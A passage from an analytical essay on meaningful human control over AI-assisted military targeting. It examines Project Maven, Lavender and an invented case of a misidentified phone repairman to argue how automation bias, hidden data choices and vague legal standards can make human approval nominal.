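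Suchman's statistics are less conclusive than her distinction. She cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 3,341 people killed by American drones in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. In that count, 190 were classed as children, 534 as civilians, 52 as high-value targets and the remaining 2,565, more than three quarters, as "other". Some of those 2,565 may have been fighters, so we can't work out from the figures how often the Americans chose the wrong person. The figures do show how little public evidence there is that the Americans identified their targets accurately.

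Suchman was particularly concerned about Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. People labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories, to train the first version. Suchman asked what the categories were and what made a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck", but the Pentagon has published little about this. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), Anna Nadibaidze, Ingvild Bode and Qiaochu Zhang report that the head of the agency now managing much of Maven says its models match or exceed humans at detecting, classifying and tracking. Even if he is right, a model can sort every vehicle as its trainers would have without anyone having shown that the vehicles in a given category are lawful targets.

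### A repairman becomes a courier

An invented case shows how this can happen to one person. A man repairs phones in a region where an armed group sends messages by courier. He drives a van between villages, collects broken phones, tests them by making calls, and returns them to their owners. An army's software proposes him as a courier after the following choices:

| Stage | What somebody chose | How it affected the repairman | What the approver sees |
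|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | To gather call records and locations, but not what callers say | Test calls look like any other calls | "Source: phone data" |
| Identity | To assume that a phone's registered owner is carrying it | His record includes trips his brother made | His name and photograph |
| Examples | To label 300 people as known couriers, including relatives who ran errands | The software learns to treat errands as suspicious | Nothing |
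| Indicators | To count night calls, changes of phone and visits to many houses | His job produces all three | Nothing |
| Cut-off | To lower the qualifying score from 90 to 80 because a commander wanted more targets | His score of 83 now puts him on the list | "83" |
| Video | To keep only the four stops that software flagged as unusual | The footage of him at his workbench is gone | A short clip labelled "deliveries" |

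Each stage resembles something that armies or intelligence agencies have reportedly done. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, an American system that reportedly used phone records to score people in Pakistan as possible couriers. Lavender's designers reportedly trained it on the characteristics of known militants. In an article that Suchman quotes, the director of an American intelligence agency recommended identifying enemies by their activity when they look like everybody else. Suchman observes that this approach turns activity into movement, and movement into changes between video frames, which software can measure. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) calls such measurable substitutes for a human being "proxy indicators".

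The change to the cut-off may do the most damage. Suppose the region has 50,000 phone users, of whom 50 are couriers. With a cut-off of 90, the software flags 40 of the couriers and 1% of everyone else, or about 500 people. With a cut-off of 80, it flags 45 couriers and 2% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. Lowering the cut-off added about 505 people to the list, of whom five were couriers. The repairman is one of those 505, so judging by his score alone, there is about a 1% chance that he is a courier. An approver who sees his score of 83 out of 100 could easily take it to mean an 83% chance.

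Suppose a conscientious approver spends twenty minutes on the man's case. She confirms that the photograph matches the man in the video, that the van is where the file says it is, and that nobody else is nearby, and then she approves. She would have rejected a school bus, so her approval isn't automatic, and she has made real decisions about the location and the bystanders. But she has no way to tell whether the man is a courier, so on that question her approval is nominal.

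The video seems to confirm the phone data only because software selected the stops and somebody labelled them as deliveries. The approver could have learned more from one conversation with a person who knew the village. An army could easily show the approver the cut-off and the number of people flagged. It would be harder to show her that the record included the brother's trips, because nobody in the army knew that.

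The example is designed to go wrong at every stage, and a real army would often catch some of these errors. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that Skynet was probably only one part of the process of identifying targets. If an independent team had established the repairman's identity before the approver received the file, the hidden choices would have mattered much less.

### Agency shared with decision-support systems

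Since 2023, researchers have applied this approach to decision-support systems such as Lavender. Bode, who co-wrote the study of air defence systems, defines human agency in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) as the ability to make choices and act. She argues that when people work with AI, this ability arises from their interaction with the system, which she calls "distributed agency", so examining the person and the software separately will not reveal who decided what. She places arrangements along a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human choices to those in which the software's output largely determines the decision.

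Bode challenges a common assumption in Western military planning, that a machine can take over one part of a job without changing the rest. A British concept note from 2018, for example, recommends dividing tasks according to what humans and machines each do best. Bode argues that this division creates new weaknesses, such as people's difficulty staying alert while monitoring a machine. Software can search more data than any team of analysts could read, but its output lacks the context that would explain why a man visits twelve houses in a day.

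Nadibaidze and colleagues distinguish software that describes a situation, software that predicts something about it, and software that recommends what to do. They warn that officers increasingly have to work within "kill webs" that connect many such systems. In Gaza, the Where's Daddy system reportedly took lists of suspects from other software and used phone locations to alert officers when a suspect came home. An officer who receives that alert can check whether the man is at home, but an earlier system and the staff who used it were supposed to have determined whether he belongs on the list.

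The 90% accuracy figure for Lavender reportedly came from samples that intelligence staff verified by hand in the first two weeks of the war, after which they stopped checking. The figure therefore describes the software only as it was in those two weeks. If anyone later lowered the cut-off, the figure no longer applied, and the person approving a strike would not necessarily have seen this on the screen. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that they could not verify the press reports about these systems, which the Israeli army disputes. Their review also cites an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90% of the work of targeting. If that is about right, a law that regulates only the person who approves the strike does not cover most of that work.

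Software may also affect the legal judgement itself. The 2023 article *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* argues that software is unfit to recommend whether an attack is proportionate, because it produces its output in a substantively different way from a commander who reasons about the law. The article adds that a system which supplies only intelligence can also shape the commander's reasoning. In the repairman's case, the word "courier" could have this effect, because a commander who reads it will give his death some military value before weighing any harm to the people around him.

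Research on distributed agency describes the problem better than it measures it. Bode does not place any actual targeting system at a measured point on her spectrum and recommends that armies map their own practices. A stronger test would give the same officers the same cases with the software's label and with only the underlying records, then compare which errors they caught in each condition.

### People misidentify targets without software

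Sceptics can fairly reply that intelligence officers were framing targets long before they had machine learning. An informant may name a neighbour because of a grudge, an analyst may then write "courier" in the file, and the officer who approves the raid may never learn about the grudge. Suchman's own sources include two such cases. Jon Lindsay, a scholar who worked with an American special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province, found that its process for generating targets reinforced the unit's narrow view of the province and its preference for raids, at the expense of understanding the people there. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, American forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans after a network of drone crews, analysts and ground troops mistook them for a threat, even though people were watching live video throughout the operation.

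Suchman acknowledges that advocates of automation cite such human mistakes as a reason to replace people. She answers that the circumstances of these incidents are too uncertain to specify in an algorithm, so there is "no technological solution". This is a reason to doubt that software will fix the problem, but it doesn't show that software makes it worse. Suchman's claim that automated analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" discriminatory and indiscriminate targeting is therefore too strong. A program might have cleared the repairman by comparing his van with every other tradesman's van in the region, which a suspicious analyst might not have done.

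Software changes two things that matter for approval. One analyst's false assumption about errands affects the files that analyst writes, while the same assumption built into a program affects everyone the program scores. When a program replaces the analyst, the approver also loses the chance to ask how he knows the man is a courier and to learn something from a hesitant answer. But a program leaves records that an investigator can examine and rerun, which is impossible with an informant's grudge. The comparison therefore depends on whether the army keeps those records and lets anyone question them. The sceptics are right that removing the software would not by itself make an approval real, but their examples also support the STS claim that what happened before an approval can decide its outcome.

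### Whether lawmakers could use the analysis

If everything from a sensor's position to a label in the training data affects human control, a legislator may reasonably ask what the law should require, since a treaty can't regulate every influence on a decision. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on military systems, argues that critiques of one type of system do not always transfer to others, so people should specify which system they mean and what risks it carries. The repairman's case, for example, is of little use in assessing a missile defence that tracks radar signals.

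Suchman proposed a much narrower rule to the CCW than her theory might suggest. She wanted to prohibit weapons that select and engage human targets without further human intervention, and she left out defences that respond to unambiguous signals from an uninhabited device. She also thought the human control a weapon needs should be defined by whether someone can make a deliberative judgement about the lawfulness of its targets. The operator who presses a button when a light comes on does not meet that standard. She told the delegates she assumed target selection could be assessed well enough to make a prohibition practicable, but she did not explain how.

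Her rule is short enough to put in a treaty, but it would not have helped the repairman. A human deliberated for twenty minutes before approving the strike, and the rule does not cover how the file came to describe the repairman as a courier. A law that reflected the STS insight would have to cover those earlier steps, which would make it longer and harder to negotiate.

Bode has tried to make the analysis practical without reducing it to a single rule. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), from the AutoPractices Project, which she led, collects recommendations from 49 people in technical, military, legal and political fields. It defines human agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do in a relevant context, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can affect how the system is used. The capacity to act includes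 the authority to refuse, at least if refusing has any effect.

In *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, Bode (2026) highlighted two measures for diplomats meeting in Geneva that June. First, users should be able to check the software's output against other sources and send challenges back to the people who built or tested it. Second, armies should document known risks and concerns and pass that documentation along the chain of command. In the repairman's case, the approver could have learned from the documentation that somebody had lowered the cut-off, and could have learned the man's trade by checking with a source in the village.

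These measures answer the charge of vagueness better than the theory does, because an inspector can check whether a record exists and whether anyone replied to a challenge. But the toolkit's best practices are not binding, and it is deliberately not tied to any specific set of systems. That makes it easier for different armies to adopt, but also leaves it open to the complaint in *Stop Saying “AI”*. A legislator would still have to decide which systems need an independent source for every target, and what should happen when no such source exists.

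### Whether shared agency dissolves responsibility

If campaigners try to protect human responsibility by adopting the theory that agency belongs to an arrangement of people and machines, they would give everyone involved a defence. An officer on trial for killing a repairman could say that the arrangement produced the target, and so could everyone else who was part of it.

Weber and Suchman called for attention both to how inseparable human and machine agency are in modern warfare and to the need to define human responsibility in law, politics and ethics. As a model, they cited feminist scholars who question categories such as gender while recognising their real effects on people's lives. Bode likewise insists that we can recognise that agency is distributed between humans and machines and still demand high-quality human agency. She also admits that distributed agency creates difficulties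 for international law, which requires a human to hold accountable. Legal scholars have suggested sharing responsibility among the people who design and use a system.

This reply keeps both ideas but does not explain how they fit together. They fit together more easily if we separate explaining a death from deciding who had a duty to prevent it. Even if the explanation involves six stages and dozens of people, a duty can still belong to one of them, such as the commander who lowered the cut-off to get more targets and could have found out what that would do. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2014) similarly observes that ordinary ideas of responsibility focus on an individual's actions and their outcomes and ignore what the technology contributed. It recommends thinking in terms of "responsibility practices" instead. Armies could, for instance, name in advance the person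 who must answer for each category and each cut-off.

The theory threatens responsibility more when people describe the software as a partner in the decision. Bode comes close to this by contrasting human and machine agency, although she warns against separating the machine's part from the people who designed it. Suchman's version is less risky because she looks for the people behind each automated step who chose the data and the labels. Investigators who follow her approach would have more people to question than those who stop at the approver, the person most likely to end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. Convicting anyone might still be difficult, since each person could have made a small, defensible choice without intending to harm a civilian.

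## The objection that "meaningful" only moves the problem

If an army can satisfy a demand for human control by having someone press a button, it can satisfy a demand for meaningful human control by having someone else certify that the button-pressing was meaningful. A sceptic can set out the objection in steps:

1. A rule requiring "human control" excludes very little, because a reflexive approval counts as control.
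2. Adding "meaningful" excludes reflexive approvals only if someone checks what the approvals were like.
3. The army that carries out the attacks usually does this checking itself, from its own records.
4. The officer who checks can sign as reflexively as the operator pressed the button.
5. So the adjective moves the rubber stamp to another desk without getting rid of it.

A stronger adjective would not help, because somebody would have to certify that as well.

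Put this way, the objection applies to almost any rule. A tax inspector can approve a false return without checking it, yet nobody concludes that tax law is empty. The sceptic therefore has to show that this standard is unusually easy to satisfy on paper. The possible reasons are that the word "meaningful" is vague, that armies can document the standard's components without changing anything, that people cannot exercise the control it requires, and that the requirement makes doubtful systems look respectable.

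### One phrase with incompatible readings

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof imagined three states that all endorse meaningful human control. State X thinks it requires informed human approval of each action a weapon takes. State Y thinks an operator only needs to oversee the weapon and be able to veto its actions. State Z thinks the original programming provides enough control. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, wrote that the drawback of the phrase's broad support was that nobody agreed on what it requires. All three states could sign the same treaty. The drone that circles a town and fires unless someone stops it within ten seconds would then be illegal in State X but legal in State Y, and State Z would allow it even without a stop button.

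Real governments differed almost as widely. According to *Does "Meaningful Human Control" Have Potential* (Neslage, 2015), Austria told the CCW in 2014 that weapons without meaningful human control already violated the laws of war. Pakistan rejected the phrase as too vague because it wanted clear language banning autonomous weapons completely. The United States also disliked the phrase, but because it wanted to keep its options open. A government that calls the phrase vague may therefore want either a stricter rule or a looser one.

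The phrase is still vague. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the law professors Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky noted that "human control" could cover human involvement at any stage of a system's life, including its design. For their own argument, they chose a narrower meaning, an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. This is roughly State Y's reading. *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* (2024), a chapter by legal scholars, calls the notion "relatively indeterminate and difficult to operationalize". In March 2026, delegates in Geneva were still sharply divided over "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the wording that replaced the phrase in their draft, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports.

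Crootof also anticipated the objection that defining "meaningful" only moves the problem. Horowitz and Scharre had defined meaningful control partly in terms of informed decisions, sufficient information and proper training. She predicted that states would accept the definition and then argue about "informed", "sufficient" and "proper". She thought this would be a more productive argument, and she was right, because officers and lawyers can discuss whether someone approving a strike on a van needs to know who is in the bakery next to it. Nobody can say how meaningful an approval should be without first saying what it is for.

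### Who applies an open standard

Lawyers can fairly answer the charge of vagueness by pointing out that law depends on vague words. Drivers, for example, must take reasonable care, but no statute lists everything this involves. As judges decide cases and publish their reasons, drivers and insurers gradually learn what "reasonable" means on an icy road.

The laws of war use open standards too. Like UNIDIR, Crootof points to the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on unnecessary suffering, which settle the extreme cases but allow honest disagreement about the rest. She adds that governments often find it easier to agree on a vague principle first. For example, they agreed that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment.

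The law on targeting is just as open to interpretation. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter published by the GCSP, describes it as "relatively indeterminate" and notes that the "reasonable commander" standard leaves soldiers considerable room in applying it. A writer for The Cove, who declined to recommend meaningful human control as a separate doctrine for Australia, still called it a substantive legal proposal rather than a slogan. The writer adds that the reasonable-commander test applies whichever formula a government prefers. Anyone who rejects "meaningful" as vague but accepts "reasonable" therefore has to explain how the two differ.

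"Meaningful" control differs from a standard like "unnecessary suffering" more in the evidence available than in the wording. A surgeon can examine a wound for signs of unnecessary suffering, and a mine-clearance team can see that mines are lying where children play. The rubble of a house doesn't show whether the officer who approved the strike spent twenty seconds on it or twenty minutes. To find out, a court would need the log, the file, a copy of what was on the screen and the officer's orders. The army holds these and usually keeps them secret.

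Targeting has no obvious body to do what judges do for road accidents. American courts have rejected victims' claims because the government is immune from suits over combat, and in 2025 Bo knew of no war crimes prosecution over an AI-enabled targeting system. Certifying a weapon before the army fields it doesn't solve this, because the certifier never sees the approvals that operators give later. Military inquiries come closest. The RAF's board on the Tornado established what the Patriot crew saw, how long they had and what the Army had taught them, and the British government published its findings. But the dead were British airmen, and the family of a phone repairman whom a foreign military killed by mistake can't expect a similar inquiry.

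Crootof expected state practice to make the standard more concrete. That could happen without courts, but armies would then be setting the standard by which others judge them. Bode and Watts already fear that governments have come to accept a minimal human role because of decades of automated air defence. Judgements of proportionality may be changing in a similar way. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, warns that armies increasingly translate legal judgement into numbers, such as a cut-off value for civilian casualties, and that targeting software speeds this up. If most commanders come to rely on a computed figure, a court that asks what a reasonable commander would have done may hear that he would have done the same.

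Crootof did propose a limit, the "floor" in her title, under which no reading of meaningful human control may weaken the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. For instance, a commander should not have to send a piloted bomber for the sake of more human control if a precision-guided missile would endanger fewer people. This is sensible, but it only excludes readings that demand too much control. State Z's reading, under which nobody need be involved after the programming, is still allowed as long as the weapon obeys the other rules. Ruling out nominal approval would also require a minimum amount of control, which Crootof did not propose.

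### Good records of bad approvals

Negotiators could set that minimum by listing what control consists of. The UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons did this, drawing on submissions from states. Masoud Zamani, who teaches international law, summarises its elements in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). Humans should retain:

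- sufficient information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law;
- the ability to exercise their judgement to the extent that IHL requires;
- the ability to limit the weapon's tasks and targets;
- the ability to restrict how long, where and on what scale it operates;
- the ability to change its objectives or missions;
- the ability to interrupt or deactivate it.

Zamani complains that the list leaves important questions open, such as how much judgement IHL requires of a human. Every item except the information is an ability, and an operator can have all of these abilities while approving every target without reading the information. More precise wording would not fix this weakness, which the American directive shares because it requires weapons that "allow" people to exercise judgement.

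Suppose that officers in an invented targeting office approve 200 proposals a day at 20 seconds each, which takes them just over an hour. Twenty of the proposals are wrong. A treaty now requires information, time and training, and the army complies conscientiously:

| Requirement | What the army adds | What happens at the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A ten-page file for each target | Nobody opens it |
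| Time | A button that stays locked for five minutes | The officers do other work until it unlocks |
| Training | A two-day course with a certificate | The officers learn which boxes to tick |
| Judgement | A form with boxes for distinction, proportionality and precautions | They tick all three |

Reviewing the list now takes nearly 17 hours of officers' time instead of one, but the officers still approve all 200 targets, including the 20 wrong ones. An inspector would find a record of 200 files, 200 five-minute intervals and 600 ticked boxes, in which only the ticks are false.

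A real army that did all this would probably benefit somewhat, because a few officers would choose to read the files. But the requirements would not ensure that anyone did, and the paperwork would look the same if nobody read them. Zamani makes a related point about training, which describes the operator's competence, not how much control the operator has over the weapon. He concludes that meaningful human control works better as a framework for designing and reviewing weapons than as a test for the battlefield.

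Holland Michel (2026) objects to the word "meaningful" in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He writes that control can't consist in following a checklist or having "a kill-switch that you'll never touch". He thinks "meaningful" is too passive because it lets an army provide the means of control without obliging anyone to use them. He would prefer "mindful" human control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted. Investigators could then ask whether the user had been attentive, had trusted the AI uncritically or had blindly dismissed it.

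"Mindful" identifies what is missing in the targeting office, but it is even easier to certify than "meaningful", because attention leaves less evidence than information does. Holland Michel calls it a measurable standard without explaining how to measure it. An officer accused of inattention would say he had been paying attention, and he could cite the five-minute interval in the log as evidence.

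His suggestion about interfaces is more useful. The system could require the user to check other sources to confirm that no civilians are near the target before it accepts an approval. A box to tick would only add another item to the form, so the user should have to enter what the other source showed, such as the number of people in the latest video. Somebody could later compare the entry with the video, and a user who never looked will often have entered the wrong number.

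The *Just Security* essay "Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons" asks governments to specify where, when and by whom humans exercise judgement, instead of giving vague assurances. This would make it harder for an army to divide a decision among so many people that none of them actually makes it. But a named person's approval can still be a formality, and the essay warns that a poor interface can make an operator's intervention "more symbolic than substantive".

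### Whether people can exercise this control

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that better forms or interfaces would be enough. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, she calls elements like those Article 36 proposes "conscientiously crafted" but argues that the technology may make them impossible to deliver. Her premise is that a tool changes the person using it. A landline lets people talk at a distance, but a smartphone has also changed how much attention they expect from one another. She thinks targeting software similarly changes how its users think about force.

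Schwarz identifies three kinds of limits. The cognitive limits are the automatic reasoning and uncritical trust that Sharkey described. She adds that users of AI may never form an accurate picture of how the system works, which they would need in order to recover when it fails.

The epistemic limits come from the data. A system can't take account of anything that nobody has turned into data, and its users may not understand how it reached a conclusion. Schwarz's example of the second problem is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms knocked 600 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes and it took years to work out why.

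The time limits are hard to remove because speed is the main reason for buying these weapons. Software that predicts and recommends also creates a sense of urgency, since each recommendation looks like an opportunity that will soon pass. Schwarz concludes that such systems "progressively close the spaces" in which people can act as moral agents.

Schwarz thought AI handled fixed categories such as cats and chairs well but struggled with friendship, enmity and culture. Current models are far better at the second group than the ones she knew, so this part of her argument is dated. But better models don't give users more time, and an AI that is usually right gives its user fewer reasons to stop and think.

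If Schwarz is right about a particular weapon, nobody can control it meaningfully, and a treaty that requires meaningful control forbids it. Her argument then supports banning that weapon and leaves the standard intact. Amoroso and Tamburrini drew this conclusion about weapons that could not explain their proposals. Lack of time doesn't excuse an army either, at least if the army chose the speed, as Human Rights Watch insists.

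This reply works only if the standard stays fixed. A government that wants the weapon has no reason to announce that control is impossible. It can more easily decide that whatever control remains is meaningful, because the word alone sets no threshold. The reply also doesn't address software that proposes targets for a human to approve, since a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it. Yet the limits Schwarz describes apply to the people who use such software, and she says explicitly that automation bias affects systems with a human in the loop.

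According to Shany and Shereshevsky, how far people defer to military AI is an open question that nobody has studied thoroughly. They cite a survey experiment in which the public trusted highly trained humans more than highly trained AI, but trusted less-trained AI more than less-trained humans. In another, national security experts were less willing to start military action when an AI had done the intelligence analysis than when human analysts had. The West Point cadets were also harder to sway than the public. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that automation bias, short decision times and machine speed "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping". That is too strong as a general rule, but one-off experiments can't test Schwarz's claim that agency wears away over time, and Holland Michel mentions a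 growing body of research in which heavy AI use weakened people's awareness of their own thinking.

Shany and Shereshevsky also answer Schwarz on philosophical grounds. They value human control because a soldier can decline to kill someone the law allows him to kill. Their example is George Orwell, who in the Spanish Civil War did not shoot an enemy soldier running along a trench, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands. They argue that a person who defers to an AI's recommendation keeps this freedom, since deferring is a choice. Soldiers already act under heavy pressure, and courts still hold them responsible.

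By this standard even the operator with the light and the button has agency, because he could refuse on a whim. But Orwell refused because he saw a man holding up his trousers. An operator who sees only a light will never come across the kind of reason that makes the freedom to refuse valuable. Shany and Shereshevsky limit their claim to human dignity and accept that the lawfulness of such software mostly depends on its accuracy and on whether people can verify its output. Their argument gives some reason to prefer a nominal approver to none, but a government should not cite it to show that a nominal approver is enough.

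Schwarz thought meaningful human control could be a valuable legal concept, but she feared that people would take compliance with it as proof that someone had made a moral decision. People could make this mistake even if meaningful control is possible.

### How a human approval makes a system acceptable

Civilian governments have already tried adding "meaningful" to a rule about human involvement. The European Union's data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which an agency could avoid by having an employee rubber-stamp the computer's answer. Regulators noticed this and began to demand human involvement that was meaningful. Ben Green of the University of Michigan studied how such rules had worked out. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills,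 8 pieces of official guidance and 10 documents about two controversial kinds of risk-assessment tool in the United States. He sorted them by what they asked of the human:

| Approach | Documents | Green's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Any token human involvement avoids the restriction |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
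| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No definition, and little evidence that its components help |

None of the seven documents in the last row contained a precise definition, but Green found that they pointed to three components. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its answer.

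He then compared each component with published research. Judges in several American jurisdictions could already disagree with software that estimated a defendant's risk, and they often did so to detain people it had recommended for release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong answers more. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify. Green did find an exception in Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their software's errors.

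Green concludes that people can't reliably do what these policies require, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look safe, an effect he calls legitimation. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence under appeal because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, but if it does, it raises all the concerns that discretion was supposed to settle.

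Legitimation also protects the people who chose the system. After faulty face recognition led Detroit's police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said the technology was wrong 96% of the time. Green cites Elish here, and the investigators do look like a moral crumple zone, even though they could have done better work.

Green's evidence has limits when applied to weapons. He found his documents by searching legislation, academic literature and news stories, so their proportions don't show how common each approach is. A judge with a risk score usually has more time than an officer with a list of targets and hears from the defendant's lawyer. This suggests that military oversight would be worse, but none of the studies tested this. Green draws on dozens of studies for the claim that people oversee algorithms badly, but relies on examples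 and reasoning for the claim that oversight rules legitimise algorithms. He doesn't measure whether the rules led any agency to adopt a system or any citizen to trust one.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026), Rosa Villar, a doctoral student in international law, applies the argument to targeting. She worries that Anthropic's refusal to supply models for fully autonomous weapons suggests that a human's authorisation is the main safeguard. In her view, armies adopt decision-support systems partly to gain public acceptance, because a human who approves each target seems to be taking care to spare civilians. She considers this legitimacy "illusory" when the software has already turned the data into a target, because the approver no longer sees the context that would give the data meaning.

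Villar doesn't object to software that only displays information and leaves people to work out who may be a lawful target. This distinction is helpful but less sharp than she makes it, because choosing which four video clips to display can settle who is a target as firmly as the word "courier". She also gives no evidence about armies' motives, and the software's speed in finding targets is an obvious other reason to buy it.

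Even so, her argument doesn't assume that anyone has bad motives. If the public objects to machines choosing whom to kill, and a nominal approval quiets the objection, then the approval has removed pressure on the army without changing who dies. The word "meaningful" could make this worse, because an official who says that every strike was under meaningful human control sounds as if he has already shown that the control was more than nominal.

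### The objections against a defined standard

A sceptic can fairly ask what would stop an army from satisfying any rule, however it is worded, with rubber-stamp approvals. Some rules are much harder to satisfy that way than others.

| Rule | How an army could comply and still rubber-stamp |
|---|---|
| Human control | Have someone press the button |
| Meaningful human control | Have a senior officer certify the approvals |
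| A full file, five minutes and a trained reviewer | Attach the file, lock the button and hold the course |
| Reviewers catch at least half of planted errors and reject at most a tenth of correct targets | Falsify the results or reveal which errors are planted |

The last rule follows from Green's main proposal. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to show by experiment that people can oversee it, and then to submit the evidence for public approval. On the earlier list of 200 targets, a reviewer who just met the two thresholds would approve 10 wrong targets and 162 right ones, so 5.8% of the approved targets would be wrong instead of 10%. A reviewer who approves everything fails the test for planted errors, while one who rejects half the list at random may pass that test but rejects too many right targets to pass the other.

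Vagueness is therefore a sound objection to the word "meaningful" on its own, but a weak one once a standard defines what meaningful control requires. People would still argue about what counts as "sufficient" information, as they do about "reasonable" care, but negotiators can replace some of the disputed words with figures. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, still thinks meaningful human control is worth adopting as a standard for the US Defense Department.

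The checklist argument becomes stronger as the elements become more precise. If a treaty demands only "meaningful" control, a critic can still say that five minutes in front of a locked button was not meaningful. Once the treaty specifies five minutes, the army can answer that it has complied. Negotiators who define the elements only as things an army must provide would give up some of this room for criticism in exchange for records of compliance. They can avoid this by also testing what reviewers do with the information and the time.

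Such tests have problems. Reviewers may concentrate harder in an exercise than they do in the fourth week of a war, and planting a false target in a live list is dangerous because somebody may attack it. Planted errors also measure only whether reviewers notice misidentified targets. Testers can't plant a disproportionate attack with the same confidence, because competent lawyers may disagree about whether it is one.

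Schwarz's argument supports the demand for meaningful control when the standard is firm. If "meaningful" is left undefined, her argument implies that governments will apply the word to whatever control they still have. If the standard includes a performance test, her argument implies that reviewers of very fast or opaque systems will fail it, in which case the army is barred from using those systems. If the reviewers pass, she was wrong about those systems, at least about catching errors.

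Legitimation is the only one of the four arguments that no definition of control can fully answer. Green argues that even perfect oversight would make it harder to oppose a system that is unjust for other reasons. Suppose officers had spent twenty minutes on each of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list and caught every case in which the software had misapplied the army's criteria. If those criteria were too lax, as +972 Magazine alleges, careful reviewers would have approved people who were not fighters, and the army could have defended the strikes more convincingly than it can now. Critics of a targeting programme should therefore be free to challenge its criteria even when the approvals are real. Careless review would still have been worse, because it would have let through the same people and the software's errors as well.

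The sceptic's point about who does the checking also applies to every rule in the table. An army that sets its own test, marks it and keeps the results secret is again certifying its own approvals. Green proposes that civilian agencies publish the evidence and let elected bodies decide. An army could show its results to a parliamentary committee with security clearance, but it would have to let somebody outside the chain of command choose the planted errors.

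## Proposals to replace final approval with earlier control

If reviewers keep failing a fair test, an army could give them more time and better evidence, or stop asking for their approval. Several scholars, one of them a former fighter pilot, recommend something close to dropping the approval. They accept that the last person in the chain often can't decide otherwise, and conclude that people who work on the attack earlier and under less pressure should have control. Earlier control works only if those people can already know what matters for judging the strike.

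### Certifying the target and the weapon

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy pilot, ran the Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cited to argue against having operators approve a single recommendation. She sees human error as a reason to rely less on operators. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she called meaningful human control "illusory" and proposed "meaningful human certification" instead.

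She compares the 1994 downing of two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq with the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In Iraq, American F-15 pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the pilots didn't know this. In Belgrade, an American aircraft bombed the embassy instead of a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away, killing three journalists. The pilots in Iraq misjudged an unknown, moving target under pressure, while the mistake in Belgrade came from faulty maps and a review that failed to catch it.

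Cummings wants humans to certify both the target and the weapon. A senior decision-maker would certify which targets are legitimate, and under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed service would have to prove that the weapon identifies such targets, and responds to unexpected events, better than humans would in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard against well-mapped buildings and bridges. In 2019, weapons that used machine learning to recognise moving targets did not meet it, so she wanted humans to keep identifying such targets. If such a weapon proved better than humans, she argues, armies would be obliged to use it.

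A test result is an average over the test conditions, so it can mislead where conditions differ. Suppose a weapon misidentifies 1% of ordinary vehicles and 21% of farm machines, while human crews misidentify 5% of both. On a test range where one vehicle in twenty is a farm machine, the weapon's error rate is 2%, lower than the crews'. In a district where 40% of the vehicles are farm machines, its error rate is 9%, nearly twice theirs. Cummings could reply that the district isn't similar to the test range, but somebody would have to make that comparison before the attack, so certification can't replace all later judgement. She also admits that engineers don't yet know how to test these systems for possible errors.

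### Control spread across planning

Ekelhof's account of the F-16 pilot bombing a target that others had vetted draws on work with more than 50 military practitioners. She found that many people make the critical decisions at different points, and that staff may approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use. She therefore asked whether the military organisation as a whole controls its targeting decisions. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she concluded that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

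The Belgrade bombing resembles her F-16 mission in that both used the same type of satellite-guided bomb against a fixed target that other people had chosen. Distributed control is real control, but the Belgrade bombing shows that it can leave nobody able to catch a mistake made at the start.

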